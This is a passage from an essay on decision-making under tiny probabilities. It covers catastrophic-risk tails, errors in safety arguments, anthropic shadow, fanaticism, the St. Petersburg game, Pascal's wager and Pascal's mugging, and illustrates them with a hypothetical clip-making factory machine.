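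Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that an economist can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail, but will be left with a very large number that depends on where the cut is. He later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

In *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, Millner (2013) sorted objections to the theorem into three groups. Some critics say the theorem may be irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis of climate policy, some reject the fat tail, and others question how the utility function behaves. Millner accepted the first two groups of objections as formally valid. The third matters most for an agent facing unknown threats, because an agent who knows little about the danger cannot easily rule out a fat tail. Whether the expected loss is finite then depends on whether utility can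 fall without limit.

Studies of climate policy support a more modest conclusion than the theorem's. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) used fat-tailed distributions in a model of the climate and the economy. Its welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but under some plausible assumptions the weight people gave to the future still mattered. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that climate scientists label "extremely unlikely". That label covers probabilities up to 5%, which is 50 million times as high as one in a billion. Weitzman's rough guesses were a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. One can take dangers like these seriously without accepting that a one-in-a-billion danger should also dominate decisions.

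### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Sometimes an agent has a scientific argument for its safety as well as a record. An engineer might study the factory's boiler and calculate that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding this year, which is far lower than 27 safe years could justify by themselves. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of an explosion if the engineer's argument is sound. The machine also needs to allow for a mistake. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, then

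P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and an explosion has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the engineer's figure. If the engineer refined the calculation and got one in a trillion, the machine's credence would hardly change, since nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

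One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make such mistakes too. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age from its heat as between 20 and 40 million years. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay also produces heat, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

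Ord and colleagues' main test case was particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would have ended up in stars and destroyed them, so the rate at which astronomers see stars explode sets an upper limit on the danger. The physicists put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the physicists' limit on the yearly risk.

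Ord and colleagues then turned to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, where the main fear was black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the danger, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million, since the Earth had about 6.5 billion people. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

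That last probability, P(*X* | not *A*), is the weakest part of their case. If the safety argument is flawed, the agent should return to the probability of disaster it would have assigned without the argument. That probability may still be small, and it might be 0.15% or one in a trillion. They admit that we have very little idea what value to use. Their formula therefore shows that a tiny reported risk can be far too low, but working out how much too low requires a prior for the disaster itself.

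Extra arguments can lower the probability further. The black-hole assessment gave three. First, black holes should evaporate almost at once. Second, if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, so any danger would also apply to those created by cosmic rays, which the Earth has survived. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of certain dense stars would show that they grow too slowly to harm the Earth. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But they share some physics, so one mistaken theory could undermine more than one.

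Ord and colleagues argue that even an agent with only 10% confidence in their method should raise a reported probability of one in a billion to about one in ten million. They also accept that people can know some very small probabilities well, as lottery organisers do.

### Can survivors learn from having survived?

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a gap in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, which had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if planets were often destroyed, all observers would be on planets that had been spared. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. This correction lowered the estimated risk from colliders to less than one in a trillion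 per year, so the gap had not hidden a large danger.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the same worry in *Anthropic shadow* (2010). The anthropic shadow is the part of the past that nobody can observe because it would have left no survivors. If half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer an asteroid strike that kills everyone nine times in ten, 500 planets are never struck and 50 are struck but have survivors. Only 9% of these 550 planets have a crater, so people who estimated the chance of a strike by counting craters would put it at 9% when it is really 50%. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), an earlier paper of Ćirković's, calls the ratio of the true probability to the estimate the "anthropic overconfidence parameter", which is 5.5 here. If strikes always killed everyone, nobody would ever find a crater, however common strikes were.

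Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this does not bias our estimates of catastrophic risk. Surviving is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and that evidence makes up for what survivors cannot see. Suppose there is a second group of 1,000 planets, on which the chance of a strike is only 5%. Of these, 950 are never struck, and 5 of the 50 that are struck survive. A person on a planet without a crater wants to know which group it belongs to. The share of inhabited planets without craters is 91% in the first group and 99.5% in the second, so the missing crater alone is weak evidence. But the second group also has many more inhabited planets, 955 against 550. Together, these facts give odds of 500 to 950 that the planet belongs to the first, more dangerous group. An astronomer who saw from a safe distance that the planet had never been struck would get the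 same odds, since half the planets in the first group and 95% in the second escape a strike. Thomas makes a similar comparison between a man called Jack and a Martian called Jill, and argues that their epistemic positions are equivalent.

Two popular rules for reasoning about one's own existence give the same answer in a simple example. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as though you were picked at random from all the observers in your world. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give more credence to worlds with more observers. A commenter called Trammell applied both rules to the example in the forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened under the title *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The yearly risk of a fatal supervolcano is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal credence, and the world lasts at most two years. Half of the high-risk worlds reach the second year, as do nine-tenths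 of the low-risk worlds. Under both rules, anyone alive in the second year should therefore lower their credence in the high risk from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 0.36.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found a small exception. With two planets instead of one, the self-sampling assumption gives 0.385 and the self-indication assumption gives 0.357. Trammell traced the gap to a different effect: the self-sampling assumption starts out favouring worlds with few observers.

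A larger shadow requires stronger assumptions. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) could make the argument work only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that people should compare themselves with a very specific class of observers. If you treat yourself as a random pick from those alive at your stage of history, your being alive is no longer evidence, because some such people will exist whether strikes are common or rare. That leaves only the 91% and the 99.5% to compare. Crisford doesn't object much to assuming many planets, but he finds the choice of class very problematic, citing Bostrom's own view that such conclusions deserve respect only if they also hold for other choices of class.

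The idea still has followers. The post *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) extends it to the future and predicts that a catastrophe short of extinction, such as a war over Taiwan, will occur by the early 2030s and delay advanced AI by years or decades. This is more speculative than the original claim, which concerned evidence that people already have. If Thomas is right about the past, the extension loses its basis too.

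The factory machine can apply Laplace's rule to an explosion that would have destroyed it just as it would to a jam that only stops the press. With the same prior and 10,000 days without either, it should give them the same probability. In the same discussion, Will Howard objected that fatal dangers might still call for different decisions, even if the probabilities are the same. He used a game in which drawing a red ball from a jar ends play. He withdrew the objection after a simulation convinced him that ordinary Bayesian updating gave the best strategy, though he had no proof that it always would.

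## Why can a very small probability decide what an agent should do?

Even after a long safe record, an unknown threat still has some probability. The factory machine was willing to give up a crate because of a danger to which it assigned a probability of only one in a billion. It decided this by maximising expected utility, so we need to know why a rational agent should follow that rule.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

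The best-known argument for the rule comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their proof in 1947. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed that the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
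2. *Transitivity.* An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and it prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
4. *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided that the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

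Continuity bears directly on safety, because a machine that refused every risk to the factory, however small, would violate the axiom. Let A be keeping the factory and gaining one crate, B keeping the factory, and C losing it. The machine must then accept some chance of losing the factory, perhaps an extremely small one, in return for one crate.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent satisfies all four axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find these utilities, we can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, we look for a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much as getting that outcome for certain. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble.

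Suppose the best outcome is 2,000 crates and the worst is none. Two machines can both satisfy the axioms and still value 1,000 crates differently. One is indifferent between 1,000 crates for certain and a 50% chance of 2,000, so 1,000 crates have a utility of 0.5 for it. The other is more cautious and needs a 70% chance of 2,000 before it will give up a certain 1,000, so the first thousand crates are worth 0.7 to it and the second thousand only 0.3.

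The theorem therefore doesn't show that utility is proportional to crates, money or lives. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) separates expected utility from expected value for this reason. An agent can obey every axiom and still prefer saving 10 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 9 or 11. The axioms also permit bounded utility, meaning that no outcome's utility can exceed a fixed limit. The factory machine took its precaution because it obeyed the axioms and also valued every crate equally.

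### Does it pay in the long run?

An older defence of maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. If an agent takes the same gamble many times, and the results are independent, the law of large numbers makes its average result almost certain to be close to the expected value. Casinos can rely on this because they take so many bets. But when the probabilities are tiny, an agent needs an enormous number of bets before it can rely on its average being close to the expected value.

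Suppose many identical factories each have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being destroyed, and each can remove the danger by giving up one crate.

| Factories | Crates spent on protection | Expected losses without protection | Chance of no losses without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000000001 factories | 99.9999999% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.001 factories | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 factory | 37% |
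| 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 factories | practically zero |

With 100 billion factories, the danger would usually destroy between 80 and 120 of them, so protection would save close to the expected five crates per factory. With a billion factories, the machines would still have a 37% chance of spending a billion crates and saving nothing. The top row shows the case of a machine that decides once, for one factory. The law of large numbers gives no reason to expect a result near the average in that case.

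Repeating the choice every day wouldn't help much, since the factory should last only 5,000 days and the first loss would end the series. The philosopher Bradley Monton similarly argues that we can't count on a long run to even out our losses, because we live only once and not for long.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If they all maximise expected value, even very improbable gambles will eventually succeed. This argument works only if the risks are independent. If a single software fault could destroy every factory at once, a billion factories amount to one trial, and many of the worst threats we can imagine would affect everyone at once. The case for maximising expected utility in a single choice has to come from the axioms, which don't involve repetition.

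### The St. Petersburg game

The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in 1713 that shows how much weight tiny probabilities can carry. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on the first toss, the player wins $2. If it comes on the second, the player wins $4, and the prize doubles with each further toss. The expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

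which is infinite. Each prize is half as likely as the one before and twice as large, so each adds exactly $1. The thirtieth prize is worth about a billion dollars and has a chance of about one in a billion, and it adds as much to the total as the $2 that half of all players win.

A player who cares only about expected winnings should therefore pay any price to play. But a player who pays $1,000 has only a 1 in 512 chance of making a profit. The expected winnings reach $1,000 only if we count prizes with chances as low as 1 in 10³⁰¹. The game gets its name from a 1738 discussion in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy by Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli, who thought any fairly reasonable person would gladly sell the chance to play for twenty ducats.

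Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to have utility grow only with the logarithm of wealth, which makes the expected gain in utility finite. But the casino can make it infinite again by raising the prizes. If utility is the number of times one must double a dollar to reach the prize, prizes of $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on have utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point back to Karl Menger in 1934. Someone can design a game like this for any agent whose utility has no upper limit.

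### Fanaticism

The St. Petersburg game needs an infinite series of prizes, but the argument about unknown threats needs only one loss that is large enough. The relevant principle is fanaticism, which holds that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure good. In Wilkinson's main example, you can either give $2,000 to a malaria charity and certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatic should fund the research, even if the number of lives were finite, as long as it were large enough.

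*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also defines a negative version of fanaticism, the one that applies to threats. On this version, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is another finite loss so bad that suffering the first for certain is better than risking the second at that probability. Russell thinks the two versions naturally go together, but logic doesn't require it.

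An agent that maximises expected utility is fanatical exactly when its utility has no upper limit, because some prize is then always large enough to make up for a small probability. Giving up expected utility may not avoid this problem, because Beckstead and Thomas have an argument that doesn't depend on it.

### The deathbed bargain

In their story, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and otherwise nothing. You accept. He then offers to multiply the years by ten again and reduce the chance by another 0.1%, and you accept that too. You keep accepting offers like this, and after an hour you have made 50,000 trades.

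| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade seems worth making, since it gives you ten times as many years for a barely noticeable extra risk. But if you make enough of them, you give up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Your chance of surviving the night falls below one half after 693 trades and below one in a billion after about 20,700.

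Beckstead and Thomas show that the argument holds whatever the numbers and the kind of good. If some larger prize always makes up for a slight fall in its probability, a series of trades can lead from any sure good to a chance of a much larger one, however small the chance. By transitivity, that chance must be better than the sure good. This leaves three options. We can accept the conclusion, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. We can hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability, which they call timidity. Or we can give up transitivity.

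A similar argument applies to losses. Suppose the factory machine is certain to lose one crate. A 0.999 chance of losing ten seems worse, and a 0.998 chance of losing a hundred seems worse still. If each further step like this is also worse, then a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of losing 10^50,000 crates is worse than certainly losing one, so the machine should give up a crate to avoid that risk. The argument doesn't assume that the machine maximises expected utility.

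### What each option costs

*Timidity.* Some people may be content to refuse the devil's later offers when the tickets add years to their own lives. Francis points out in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, that refusing is harder to accept when each ticket instead saves ten times as many lives as the last.

Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument about a raffle. Suppose a mechanism will save 1,000 lives if someone draws the golden ticket, which happens with probability 0.1. An engineer offers to replace it with one that saves 10,000 lives but malfunctions 1% of the time, and then saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. The next model saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such improvements, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives when it works and none when it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 0.1 to 0.099. If a timid agent thinks this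 is no better than the original, it must reject at least one of the improvements, though each one saves ten times as many lives when the mechanism works and only one fewer in the rare case that it malfunctions.

Timid agents also have to care about places they can't affect. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain a million happy lives if its star is stable, which has a probability of one half. You can create either a trillion times as many lives here if the star is stable, or a million here in some other case that is less than a trillionth as likely. The first option seems far better. But if you count lives in both galaxies, the first option gives you a one-half chance of a vast number of lives, while the second gives you a slightly higher chance of at least a million. A timid agent may refuse to accept a slightly lower probability in exchange for many more lives. With suitable numbers, it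 will judge the first option no better than the second, even though it would have judged the first better if the distant galaxy had been empty.

A reckless agent faces the problems of the St. Petersburg game whatever decision rule it uses. For any prize, there is a second prize so large that a one-half chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, then a third so large that a one-quarter chance of it is better than the second, and so on. A game that combines all these chances is better than any of its possible results. Suppose the agent has played the game but hasn't yet looked at its prize. It already knows that, whatever the prize is, it would rather give it back and play again.

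A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite good to any finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly sure infinite goods are impossible. They could use their resources to build a finite utopia, but if they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything looking for a way to create an infinite good until they were certain that there was none.

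*Intransitivity.* Beckstead and Thomas say little about this option, and refer readers to the philosopher Larry Temkin. A standard objection to it is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. Suppose you prefer each of the devil's tickets to the previous one, but prefer the first to the last. After the 50,000th trade, the devil can offer you the original ticket back for a day of your remaining year. If you accept, you have lost a day to get back the ticket you started with, and the devil can repeat the whole series.

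Uncertainty between these options may favour recklessness. Suppose you have some credence in several theories of value, and you maximise expected utility when uncertain about them, as you would with any other uncertainty. Suppose you also never go against an option that all the theories favour. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that your utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight for each. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even a tiny credence in a reckless theory makes you reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could instead be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty in this way. For example, an agent could follow the theory it finds most probable.

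### Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism

Many people reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. Wilkinson puts little trust in this reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being false as on one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results weaken the objection, but they don't show that fanaticism is true.

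His first argument for it is a version of the devil's trades, and he concedes that a critic might reject one of those trades without much discomfort. His next argument is that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply every result in both by the same amount. Suppose the factory machine thinks a one-in-a-billion chance of crates, however many, is never better than 1,000 crates for certain. Suppose it also thinks a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵ crates is better than one crate for certain. If we multiply the results in this second comparison by 1,000, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁸ crates should be better than 1,000 crates for certain, which contradicts the machine's first judgment.

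The machine could avoid the contradiction by refusing to give up even one certain crate, or any fraction of one, for the long shot. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than a single clip at the higher one. Wilkinson finds this just as absurd. He accepts that the hundredth apple may be worth less than the first, and that the same can be true of money, but his argument is about moral value, and he assumes that each extra happy life adds as much as the last. A critic who thinks utility can level off even when value doesn't will reject the argument at this point.

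Wilkinson's remaining arguments involve uncertainty about ancient history. Suppose an agent thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain. Suppose it also cares about the total value in the world, past and future, and is very unsure how much value there was in ancient Egypt. Its choice can't affect ancient Egypt, so what happened there should make no difference to what it chooses.

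But uncertainty about Egypt can make a difference if the agent accepts stochastic dominance, a widely accepted principle for comparing gambles. One gamble is better than another under this principle if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Saving one life raises the total by one. If the agent's uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough and has fat enough tails, this hardly changes the chance of reaching any particular total, and a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous gain improves that chance by more. The risky option is then better overall, even though the agent thinks it is no better by itself. In this example, the measure of spread must be at least a billion lives for one suitable family of distributions.

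Suppose the uncertainty is about the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, and that years of archaeology could remove it. Whatever the archaeologists found, their findings would add the same known amount to both options, and the agent would again think the risky one is no better. The agent knows this in advance, but has to prefer the risky option until the archaeologists finish. Wilkinson calls this deeply irrational and thinks fanaticism is much easier to accept.

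### Why Russell is not persuaded

Russell finds two of these arguments, about distant galaxies and the Indus Valley, unpersuasive because the general principles that make them attractive also count against fanaticism.

The principle behind the Indus Valley argument is that if you know you will judge one option no better than another whatever you learn, you should judge it no better now. A fanatic violates this principle too. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two independent games of the St. Petersburg kind, and the second pays slightly more at every stage. The second is better by stochastic dominance, so the fanatic has to judge it better beforehand. But any result of the second game is a finite prize, and a fanatic would rather have the first game, still unplayed, than any finite prize. The fanatic will therefore judge the second game no better than the first, whatever its result.

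The galaxy argument assumes that distant events don't affect which local option is better. Russell's counterexample uses a game, W, that creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Games X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7, and so on). W is clearly better than either. On that assumption, two copies of W, one here and one in another galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there.

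However, we can link the games so that an extra coin toss decides which of X and Y creates a single life, while the other creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. Each game keeps its original probabilities, but X and Y together now always create as many lives as the two copies of W. Neither pair can be better if they always have the same result. If only the number of lives matters and stochastic dominance is true, then distant events must sometimes make a difference, which is a problem for fanatics as well as for the timid.

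Both arguments can be repaired by weakening their principles. The galaxy argument needs its principle only for gambles with finitely many possible results, which excludes W, X and Y. A weaker version of the Indus Valley principle, together with some further assumptions, implies that at least one of positive and negative fanaticism is true. But Russell sees no clear reason to accept the weaker principles once the general ones have failed, and he leaves open whether fanaticism is true.

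One of his examples shows why an agent might ignore tiny chances of a large gain and still let tiny chances of a large loss decide what it does. The agent assigns *n* happy lives a utility of −1/2ⁿ. This rises from −1 towards 0 as *n* grows from zero, so the agent would never give up one certain happy life for a one-in-a-billion chance of any number of them. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome never changes its preferences. If we extend the formula to unhappy lives by making *n* negative, ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024 and forty have about −1.1 trillion. A one-in-a-billion risk of forty unhappy lives then has an expected utility of about −1,100, so the agent would rather create ten for certain than take that risk.

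### Setting formal decision theory aside

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that we can refuse to choose between the three options. He sees formal decision theory as a model of rational choice that is useful for some decisions but unreliable when the values are huge. People behaved rationally for hundreds of thousands of years without it. Physicists don't apply both quantum mechanics and general relativity to every problem, although each seems perfectly general. Many supporters of decision theory already admit that it fails for games with infinite expected value. Schwitzgebel thinks we may disregard the theory's recommendations when a probability is below some vague threshold, and that asking for a precise threshold is a mistake.

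Richard Chappell, another philosopher, objected in the comments that formal theories don't cause the problem. Anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be timid, reckless or intransitive, with or without a written theory. If such cases have no right answer, then rationality itself fails there, and blaming formal models is misleading. Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance. Meeting the devil would upset so many of his beliefs that he can't say now what would be reasonable then, and he isn't sure he could even understand what 10^500 years of life would be.

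This position is sensible for a person who will never receive such an offer. It is less useful to anyone designing the factory machine, because the machine's program will have to accept or refuse whenever someone describes a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

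## What is Pascal's mugging, and why does it break the calculation?

The best-known offer of this kind comes from Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician who died in 1662. In notes for an unfinished book, he argued that believing in God, or trying to, is the best bet even for people who doubt that God exists. He didn't try to prove God's existence.

### Pascal's wager and infinite utilities

Pascal began with an ordinary gamble in which someone stakes one life on an even chance of winning three. The bet is worth taking because it returns 1.5 lives on average. Religion offers an eternity of happiness instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* assigns infinite utility to salvation and finite utilities to everything else.

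| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | infinite | finite | infinite |
| Bet against God | finite | finite | finite |

Any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinity, so it makes no difference whether *p* is one half or one in a billion. The argument applies to anyone whose credence is above zero.

The same arithmetic gives every other action infinite expected utility too. Suppose you toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so by this calculation tossing the coin is exactly as good as betting on God outright. The philosophers Duff and Hájek both made this objection. Going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected utility, because there is some chance that you will end up believing in God anyway. So does trying hard to remain an atheist, since you might fail.

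Monton replied that if the coin lands tails, you are back where you started and have the same reason to toss it again, so you will bet on God eventually. But not every such strategy guarantees that you will eventually bet on God. If you roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and bet on God only when you roll a 1, the chance that you ever do so is one half.

Rejecting Pascal's premises doesn't fully solve the problem either. If you think there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that he described your situation correctly, all your options tie, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. Adding an infinite punishment makes matters worse, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Infinity plus 5 and infinity plus 7 both equal infinity, so the answer could as easily be 5 as 7.

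*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) removes some of these ties by using the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers of different sizes. If heaven is worth an infinite number *H*, then a one-half chance of it is worth *H*/2, which is less than *H*, so betting on God outright is better than tossing the coin. But even a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven is still worth more than any finite good.

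An infinite loss would therefore be a poor reason for the factory machine to put protection first. With ordinary infinities, building a bunker and making clips would have the same expected value, because a machine that makes clips today might still build the bunker tomorrow.

### Five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described an equally forceful case that doesn't involve infinity. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

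The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth invented. One arrow means raising to a power, and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of powers, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3)

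A tower of four threes, 3^(3^(3^3)), is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe has about 81.

Yudkowsky was worried about what a machine would do if it took its probabilities from a Solomonoff prior. This prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives each computable hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is a precise version of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations. But the weight doesn't depend on how long the program runs or how much memory it needs, and a very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3.

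The stranger's whole story needs a longer program, because our world would have to be a simulation inside a much larger one and the stranger would have to be in contact with somebody outside. The story is therefore far less probable than its short length might suggest, but its probability is not nearly small enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky imagined a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

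Suppose the factory machine uses this prior. One factory can make at most 5 billion crates, but the prior also gives some weight to worlds in which far more crates are at stake. Suppose describing such a world takes 1,000 bits, plus one bit for each arrow used to write the number of crates at stake.

| Crates at stake | Weight of the hypothesis | Expected loss in crates |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹ | about 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
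| 3↑↑3 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰² | about 10⁻²⁸⁹ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰³ | too large to write out |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁴ | incomparably larger still |

The weight halves with each row, but from the third row on this makes almost no difference to the expected loss. The argument about unknown threats required *p* to stay fixed as *L* grew. Under a Solomonoff prior, *p* does fall, but much too slowly to offset the growth in *L*.

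Being extremely confident that the stranger is lying wouldn't help the machine. One commenter on the post considered an agent whose credence in the threat is only 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of lives at stake. The expected loss is then *N*/√*N*, or √*N* lives, which is still unimaginably large. Another commenter worried that if an agent paid, anyone could control it by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers, and word would get around.

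Most people would laugh and walk on. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he couldn't state the rule that made him refuse. A machine will refuse only if its program leads it to. He noted that rival gods provide an easy answer to Pascal's original wager, because infinite payoffs are indistinguishable and can cancel out. Finite stakes would cancel only if the probabilities on each side balanced exactly. Otherwise, any tiny difference between them would decide what the machine did.

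### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. He has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a promise to pay back ten times that. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which is 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay that much, or even to have it.

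The mugger then claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal values every happy day equally, no matter how many he has or how far off they are, and he sets no upper limit on utility. When pressed for numbers, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and the probability that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion.

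The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 100 days, minus the one day Pascal gives up. Pascal says he has been having doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that this offer involves none. Pascal can't find a mistake in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

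Pascal was more sensible when he refused the 20,000 livres, because he lowered the probability as the prize rose. With the Seventh Dimension offer, he committed himself to one probability for every promise. Baumann (2009), in a reply in the same journal, pointed out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has fixed the probability, so Pascal could have insisted on hearing the prize first. He would still have had to decide how much to lower his credence, and a Solomonoff prior wouldn't lower it enough.

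The story doesn't need magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel set in a present-day pub, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal's to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible claims about how many people may live in the long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect them.

### Why the calculation fails without a mugger

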